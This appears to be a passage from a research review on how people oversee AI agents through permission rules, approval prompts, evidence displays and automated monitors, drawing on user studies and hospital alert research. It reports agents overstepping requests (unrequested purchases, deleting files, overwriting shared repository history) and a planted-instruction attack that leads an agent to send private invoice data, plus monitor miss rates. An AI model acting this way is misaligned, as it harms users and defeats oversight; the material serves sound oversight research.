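A standing rule should avoid some of these problems because people can make it calmly, before any request interrupts them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands.

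The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. These included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight necessary actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

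| | Prompts for every action | Prompts filtered by a model | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group with their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because their rules left most decisions for later. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Between them, the 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach:

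- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 run.
- "Ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66.

If these participants had approved 40.3% of the overreach they were asked about, as the people who answered every prompt did, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the group with no rules. The weaker protection therefore came almost entirely from how people answered the prompts rather than from careless "allow" rules.

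Selection could explain some of the difference in answers, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it and were probably the most likely to say no. But even if they would have denied all 31 overreaching actions in those categories, and people with "allow" rules would have approved all 15 of theirs, the group would still have approved 60% of its overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Selection can therefore explain only about a quarter of the gap.

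The study can't show what explains the rest. People who have written rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, or may take a prompt as a sign that the action complies with their rules, when a prompt under an "ask" rule shows only that the action is in the category the rule covers. All three groups reported feeling a lot of control, and Yan found no reliable difference between them.

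Choosing "ask" was often sensible given what participants knew. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known that every action in that category would be unwanted.

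Participants also sometimes went against their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle several examples. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later got a prompt for the same kind of overreach under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, but a "never" rule would have blocked these actions.

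Writing rules didn't clearly save time either. Participants with rules spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set up the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who answered every prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over many days, because people write the rules only once.

### How far Yan's comparison can be trusted

The three groups differed in more than who made the rules. Participants with rules also had an extra task at the start, received different instructions and saw a different set of prompts. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs and can't isolate the effect of writing a rule.

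Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with rules after the initial random assignment. Among participants recruited before these additions, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every prompt, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The extra recruits therefore don't explain the result, though the earlier group with rules had only 16 people. In the full sample, the difference between the group with rules and the group with filtered prompts was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

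The comparison of approval rates at the prompts was exploratory, because Yan hadn't committed to it before collecting the data. It supports an explanation of the result, but less firmly than the main comparison supports the result itself.

Overreach isn't always harmful or even unwanted. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might welcome, and 88% of the people who answered every prompt approved it. Excluding that call, the same group blocked 68% of the overreach. A rule can be too strict for an action that a user didn't request but would welcome, and Yan's measure doesn't count recognising such an action as a success.

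### Why these reviewers caught more than the coding testers

People who answered every prompt in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's coding experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants also let 94% of the necessary actions run, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished overreach from necessary actions, was about 1.8.

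Yan told participants to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant, which made reviewing their main task, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Like Hossain's volunteers, Yan's participants had no other task to finish and often saw requests they should refuse.

The participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, five of which described something the user hadn't asked for. These questions may have taught them to look for what the study measured, and people who install an agent at home don't get that preparation.

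The overreach was also easier to recognise, because the screen described each action in plain words, such as buying a lounge pass, and gave the amount or recipient. A tester facing a shell command had to work out what it would do.

Fatigue probably explains less of the gap, since the coding testers did badly even early in their sessions. No experiment has separated the other explanations, so Yan's figures don't show that people outside software are better reviewers. But they add to the evidence that two options can be enough when the actions are easy to understand and reviewing is the main task.

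### Allow rules in practice

Users of coding agents seem readier to write permissive rules than Yan's participants were. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands in Bash, a program that runs typed commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any Bash command and another 43% have rules that are almost as broad. These two figures may be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule has one that barely limits the agent, or only of those who wrote rules, in which case nearly half do.

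The 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter, which is a program, such as Python, that runs other programs. A developer might write such a rule to stop confirming harmless test scripts, thinking only of the scripts they have seen so far. But a Python script can also delete files or send data to another computer, so the rule allows nearly everything that a rule allowing all commands would.

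According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the permission prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Users can still write broader rules in their settings. Of all users, 62% have clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command or used the mode that skips permission checks.

Another coding agent, OpenCode, lets users approve a group of similar commands, a middle ground between approving one command and approving all of them. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), its prompt shows the user one exact command, but choosing "always allow" creates a rule for the whole group. For example, always allowing one command that saves changes with the version-control program Git also allows other uses of "git commit", but not every use of Git. A list of about 130 entries, written by a language model, determines how broad each group is.

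Rules in everyday language are easier to understand, but software then has to decide which actions they cover. Yan built a separate tool that uses a language model to sort other programs' functions into categories. In a test on 120 functions, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of those it should have covered and stopped 4% of those it shouldn't have. When the tool instead asked the user about uncertain cases, the share of functions that wrongly escaped review fell from 14% to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%.

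A rule can also work as written and still allow something the user didn't intend. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Checking actions against a list of permitted folders can't detect that kind of mistake, but a person who saw the change beside the original request might.

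In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they refuse blanket approval and prefer to be asked each time. Another 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Someone who is asked about every action and always says yes is interrupted each time but is no better protected than if a standing rule had allowed every action.

### Predicting what a user would allow

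Software could predict people's answers so that they don't have to respond to prompts or write rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in situations such as booking travel or managing their health. They built a system that predicts a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences.

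The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when it predicted only those it was most confident about. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier answers, and answers from one to four earlier tasks improved that by 10.8%. People's preferences were therefore consistent enough to predict fairly well, at least for sharing data in imagined situations.

A system that predicts reviewers' decisions can be highly accurate without providing any protection. For Claude Code's permission prompts, a system that always predicted "yes" would be right 97% of the time and would never block anything. Developers who want to use prediction as a safeguard need to measure how often it catches actions that should be blocked.

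Designers also have to decide which answers the system should learn from, since approvals given without reading the request would mislead it just as they would mislead an agent in training. In Salerno's survey, 33.6% of people said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and some interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts without much thought. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Wu and colleagues used answers to hypothetical questions, which people may consider more carefully, but Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow.

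Yan suggests that software could use repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule, which would take effect only if the user confirmed it. If someone keeps approving messages to one colleague, for example, the software could offer to allow those automatically and continue to ask about everyone else. For the shop, a useful rule might allow a refund email only if the amount matches the order record and the customer appears in the returns ledger. The 38 correct emails would go out without a prompt, and the manager would review only the two wrong ones.

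## What the reviewer can see and check

Even if software passes only the two wrong refund emails to the shop manager, the manager still has to see what is wrong with them. One rival explanation of poor review, then, is that reviewers lack evidence rather than options. On this view, options affect how easily a reviewer can deal with an error, but not whether they find it.

Some controls are both options and sources of evidence. If the $480 links to the order record, the manager can choose to open the record and check the figure. Opening a source or tracing a figure back to where the agent got it is therefore an option in its own right, like editing or commenting. A link takes up less of the screen than showing the record automatically, but it helps only a manager who is careful or suspicious enough to click it.

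### What a command doesn't show

The text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of "python3 setup.py" in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The command looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let agents do so. An uninformative prompt contributed to 31 of these, while 80 involved users who had let actions run without approval. People don't report incidents at random, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that clearer prompts would have helped in fewer cases than getting users to review actions at all.

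Zhong and colleagues' remedy, YoloFS, lets a command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, so they don't have to guess from the command's text what it did. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would have to spot them. This approach works only for changes that software can hold back. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

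Developers seem to check code more closely than actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. General carelessness can't explain this difference. One possible reason is that code review displays every changed line, whereas a command can have effects that never appear in the code. Another is that developers have to maintain the code afterwards but expect most commands to have no lasting effects.

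Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and face more prompts, but the result still gives little reason to think that warnings alone make people careful.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell what is wrong with an action even from a complete description of it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the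 file name is ordinary, but the email would send the data the user wanted to keep private.

The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure. A form for editing the recipient and the file name wouldn't help, because neither looks wrong. To find the problem, the reviewer has to know what the user ruled out and where the file's contents came from.

The volunteers in their experiment, who could only approve or deny, saw one of four screens:

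- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps in order of time.
- The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, had the same facts as the log but organised them around the outcome.

In the invoice example, the ledger quoted the user's restriction at the top. A sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries that supported this sentence, which didn't call the action a violation.

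Each of the 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| | Plain prompt | Exact inputs | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Sound requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| d′ (sensitivity) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| c (criterion) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

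The last two rows come from the pooled counts. With the plain prompt, people stopped 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 sound ones, so

d′ = z(54/120) − z(10/120) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26.

Each more informative screen made people both better at telling the requests apart and readier to reject them.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the log instead of the plain prompt, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger, which had the same information in a different arrangement. The second effect is uncertain. After adjusting for task, workflow length and other differences, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

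It is also unclear why the ledger would help. If its advantage came from connecting the agent's steps, it should mainly help with cumulative violations. But it reduced unsafe approvals by about the same amount for violations visible in the request itself (from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40) as for cumulative ones (from 29 of 80 to 22 of 80). For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. These groups are too small to show whether connecting the steps explains the advantage.

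### Whether the summary is right

The ledger's summary helps only if it is correct. Monitoring software writes it from its own record of the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's account of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links that file to everything the agent used to make it. But a legitimate file of totals comes from the raw invoice rows too, so the monitor also has to record how the agent made the file.

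In a test without reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 sound ones. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with a full record of the agent's activity, but only 51 with a partial one. When the monitor misses a connection, the reviewer's screen looks in order but lacks the fact that matters. Hossain and colleagues say a further study should show people deliberately wrong summaries. Many people would probably accept them because of automation bias.

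Human review may be unnecessary when software can recognise a violation. When the monitor blocked suspicious actions automatically, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. A human reviewer may therefore be most useful when the monitor does not have enough information to identify a violation, provided the screen shows the reviewer what is missing.

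### Checking an agent's work against its own record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how people check the work of Magentic-UI. The system keeps a record of the agent's plan, actions and explanations, with screenshots of the websites it visited.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Four of the 12 participants wanted more choices than accept or reject when the agent asked for approval, but more choices would not have helped the three who didn't notice that the agent had estimated the price.

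The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the designs, so some of that gap may reflect errors that were easier to spot.

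Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Reviewers seem to make the same mistake with plausible plans. An agent can choose sensible steps and still misread a price during one of them, and a summary of the steps won't reveal the error.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in units of their spread.

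| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few participants, all three estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the time saved includes zero. The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two sound answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. Participants who missed an error felt surer of their judgment with the new display.

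The check marks may partly explain this result. The display put a green mark beside a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as complete, even if the record was wrong, so a reviewer who relied on the mark was comparing one of the agent's claims with another. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a better display.

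### Opening the pages the agent used

A reviewer who opens the original source doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that makes this easier for reviewers of agents that browse the web. They first examined records of 96 tasks and found that the agents took about 12 steps on average, of which only about 3 mattered for checking the answer. The rest were things like loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

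HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent's answer is based on, then reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant passages highlighted. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, a reviewer can see the wrong location, change it on the page and get a new result without setting the other filters again.

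The researchers asked 14 people to check eight answers each, half of them wrong. The participants used HANSEL for half of the checks, and for the rest they had the agent's answer, links to its sources and a list of its steps. When they got the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. Without the tool, they often repeated the agent's searches in a separate browser.

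Accuracy improved less clearly. Participants submitted the right answer in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected but didn't look closely at whether it had taken them correctly.

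HANSEL changes the reviewer's options as well as the evidence, because people can search and filter on the pages it opens. The experiment therefore can't show whether they saved time because they found the right page sooner or because they could change what it displayed.

The benefit of better displays is clearer when people already know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about agents' records, such as what files an agent had produced and how it had spent its time. With a redesigned display, they answered in 90 seconds on average instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%. But each question told them which fact to find, whereas someone reviewing an approval request first has to work out which fact might be wrong.

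### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit, though not always consciously. On their account, an explanation makes people more careful only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves. If the two take about the same effort, many people will skip both and accept the answer.

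A simple way to write this is that checking pays when

p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, q is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss that the reviewer can then prevent, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose that one refund in 100 is too high by $432 and that a check finds three quarters of these errors. Each check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.75 × $432, or $3.24. If the order record is beside the amount, checking might take 15 seconds, which costs about 13 cents for a manager paid $30 an hour. If finding the record takes ten minutes, the check costs $5, and approving the refund without looking is cheaper.

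Options can matter in this account too. An edit button lets the manager fix the $480 without delaying the correct emails, which makes finding the error more useful. But the button can't make up for missing evidence, because q is zero if no check can reveal the error.

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total. In the main task, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit, and its error rate was usually 20%. Some participants also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

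Highlighting the route made no reliable difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see it. A list of directions, such as "left, up, right", was no better than no explanation, presumably because it took so much work to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong suggestion.

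The mazes were a favourable case for reviewers because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. An agent that misreads an order record, however, may give a consistent explanation for a wrong refund of $480. Software that could mark an agent's error in blue could also often correct or block the error without a reviewer.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue similarly in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations in general improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper lists 29 experiments. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In the 24 where it didn't, people and AI together outperformed both in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations. These results are weaker evidence than a new test would be, because Fok and Weld designed the theory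 to explain results like these.

The results for approval screens fit this account reasonably well. With the plain prompt, reviewers could not check where the auditor's file came from, so they had to either trust the request or refuse it. The log made checking possible but slow, and the ledger made it somewhat faster. Patient photographs may reduce wrong-patient orders for the same reason, since recognising a face takes almost no effort.

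The studies of Magentic-UI and HANSEL are harder to reconcile with this account, because checking seems to have become faster in both without a clear gain in accuracy. Participants had been told to judge or correct the answers, so they would have checked anyway, and easier checking mainly saved them time. If the account is right, easier checking should have a larger effect on busy people who would otherwise not check at all, such as a developer answering prompts while writing code, but neither study tested that.

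It also matters whether the evidence comes from the agent itself. A reviewer can check an AI's route through a maze against the walls, which don't depend on the AI. The Magentic-UI check marks came from the agent's own record, so they made it easier to confirm the agent's account but not to find out whether that account was true. In the shop example, an order record that the software fetches directly gives the reviewer independent evidence, whereas a note that the agent has "verified all amounts" is only the agent's own account.

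Even good evidence from the pages an agent visited cannot prove that it visited all the pages it should have. One Magentic-UI participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. HANSEL has the same limit because it selects only from pages the agent opened.

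## How many requests a reviewer gets

The second rival explanation of poor review is that reviewers get too many requests. Good evidence helps only if the reviewer looks at it, and a developer answering the fiftieth prompt of the day may not. On this view, no edit button, comment box or better display can make up for having to answer too often, so designers should remove most of the requests.

The view that reviewers should get fewer requests has three premises: people have limited attention, they review each request better when they get fewer, and something else, such as a fixed rule or a second AI model, can safely handle the requests they no longer see.

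*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. Each routine action a guard refers uses attention that the person needs for a dangerous one, so the second guard may be less safe, though most people would assume the opposite. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from human reviewers, but observations of real people are consistent with them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and Zhong and colleagues report that some users turn approval off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno and colleagues suggest that delivery pressure also leads people to approve repeatedly. Fewer prompts would only partly help with that, because the deadline would remain.

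### How often doctors override drug alerts

The second premise is easiest to test in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. A doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. An override resembles an approval because the order goes ahead.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates for alerts ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where inpatient orders set off 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered, and prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts.

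A high override rate doesn't prove inattention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at one hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but the pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Most of those overrides were apparently right, and the alerts were poor. Other hospitals had less reassuring results. Across the 23 studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

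*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for the cause of this fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder they got per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians with more patients or visits didn't accept fewer, and responses to six new reminders didn't decline over the following months. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain if all alerts use up the same limited attention. The study didn't assign clinicians to different numbers of reminders, so those who got the most may also have got the least relevant ones.

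### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after. The share of orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and prescribers cancelled 7.4% of the orders that set off an alert, up from 5.3%.

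To separate the types of alert, the researchers looked at orders with only one.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Prescribers did not also accept more of the duplicate and allergy alerts, which suggests that they did not use the attention they saved on the remaining alerts.

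Even the rise in the acceptance of interaction alerts, from 2.1% to 3.9%, may not reflect better review. The hospital couldn't tell severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier records, so prescribers may always have accepted 3.9% of the severe ones. If they did, and there were about as many severe alerts before the change as after it, they accepted about 1.5% of intermediate alerts, and removing those would have raised the average without any change in behaviour. Prescribers also cancelled fewer orders after a single interaction alert (175, down from 398), and some of the lost cancellations may have been useful.

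The hospital still had many alerts after the change, so cutting more of them might have worked better. But *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design* notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate, so a hospital can't know in advance how many to cut.

Alerts chosen for relevance are accepted more often. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors accepted 40% of the screened interaction alerts. In *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*, doctors overrode only 15% of alerts from rules covering 150 error-prone drugs. These figures don't show that the doctors were more attentive, because people would be expected to accept more alerts when more of them are right, even without reading them more carefully.

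Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, piloted alerts that appeared when a prescription for one of two blood thinners departed from the drug's label. Only 6.6% of the alerts were false alarms, and the 134 prescribers got an average of 1.8 each over nine months. They changed or cancelled the prescription in 83 of 243 cases (34.2%). That is far above the rates at Bayview, but two thirds of the prescriptions stayed the same even though the alerts were accurate and rare. The pilot randomly assigned prescribers to one of two alert designs, so it can't show how they would have responded to more alerts or what they would have done with none.

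A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units measured which drugs patients received, rather than how doctors responded to alerts. According to the summary in *computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations when alerts were limited to combinations that matter in intensive care. Only five of the units had interaction alerts beforehand, so the result mixes the effect of removing poor alerts with the effect of introducing good ones.

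Evidence from pharmacies also supports targeting. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues, 2013) reviewed five studies of alerts about specific dangers, and errors or harm fell in all five. In one trial, 33% of doses for patients with poor kidney function were wrong with alerts, compared with 49% without. But in four of the studies the software also withheld the usual prescription label until the pharmacist dealt with the problem, so this required step may explain part of the improvement. One of the trials ended early because of false alarms.

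The second premise therefore holds better for the relevance of requests than for their number. Yan's study of AI agents fits this pattern. A model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 for some participants, but they blocked no more overreach than participants who answered all 18.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

A filter also changes how often the reviewer sees a harmful request, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and study it with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target in a series of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

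One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that most misses of rare targets come from an incomplete search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give more weight to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

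*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect appears even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and that it is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

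An approval request differs from a picture in that a reviewer can read a whole command and still not understand it. But results from studies of agents fit the effect. In Hossain's experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewers with the plainest prompts caught 45% of them. In Yan's, 7 of the 18 requests were unsafe, and reviewers with the plainest prompts caught 60%. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and caught it 13.6% of the time. The studies also differed in other ways, such as whether reviewing was the main task.

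### How a filter changes what the reviewer sees

Suppose an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A filter flags 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of sound ones, the rates Anthropic first reported for its automated check. On average, it flags 0.83 × 20 = 16.6 harmful actions and 0.004 × 980 = 3.9 sound ones. The effect on the reviewer depends on what the software does with the flagged actions.

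| Design | Requests the reviewer sees | Harmful ones among them | Share harmful | Harmful actions that skip both the reviewer and a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Reviewer sees a random tenth | 100 | 2 | 2% | 18 |
| Reviewer sees what the filter flags | 20.5 | 16.6 | 81% | 3.4 |
| Filter blocks what it flags, reviewer sees the rest | 979.5 | 3.4 | 0.35% | 0 |

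Showing the reviewer only the flagged actions cuts the number of requests by 98%, and most of the remaining requests are for harmful actions. This should help with both fatigue and the prevalence effect, but it leaves 3.4 of the 20 harmful actions unreviewed. Filtering can help inattentive reviewers much more than careful ones. A careful reviewer who would catch 15 of the 20 without a filter has to catch 90% of the flagged harmful actions to do as well with one. A reviewer who would catch only 13.6% without a filter does better with one if they catch more than about 16% of the flagged harmful actions.

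Blocking the flagged actions and sending everything else to a person gives every action some kind of check, but the reviewer still has nearly 1,000 requests to read, and only about one in 290 is harmful. That is close to the rate of breast cancer in screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cases per 1,000 women. The filter has also already missed these harmful actions, and people may find them hard to recognise too.

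These shares depend heavily on the agent. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the same filter would flag about five per 1,000, and four of those five would be sound.

### How Anthropic's automated check decides

Whether a reviewer can safely leave most requests to an automated system depends on how that system decides. In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the model that checks actions. Anthropic explains that fixed rules allow the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review changes later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the model.

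The model checks actions in two stages and handles most of them without a reviewer. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, it checks the same action again, reasoning step by step, which removes most of the false alarms. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, though it may ask the user for approval instead. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

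The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic hides the explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But this means the model can't check where the agent got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job, the model can't check whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

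In the refund example, the model would receive the manager's instruction and the 40 emails, but not the order record that shows $48. It could stop the agent from sending customers' details to a stranger, but without that record it could not detect that $480 was wrong. Anthropic tuned the check to catch agents that go beyond what the user authorised or misjudge how much an action will affect. To catch a wrong amount in an authorised email, the shop would need different software that compares the amounts with the order records.

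### How often the check is wrong

When Anthropic first tested the full system, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the oversteps but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. By using the full system, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

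With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared code repository. A reviewer who had given that instruction would know what they meant by it, which the model did not, and could catch the mistake if they read the approval request.

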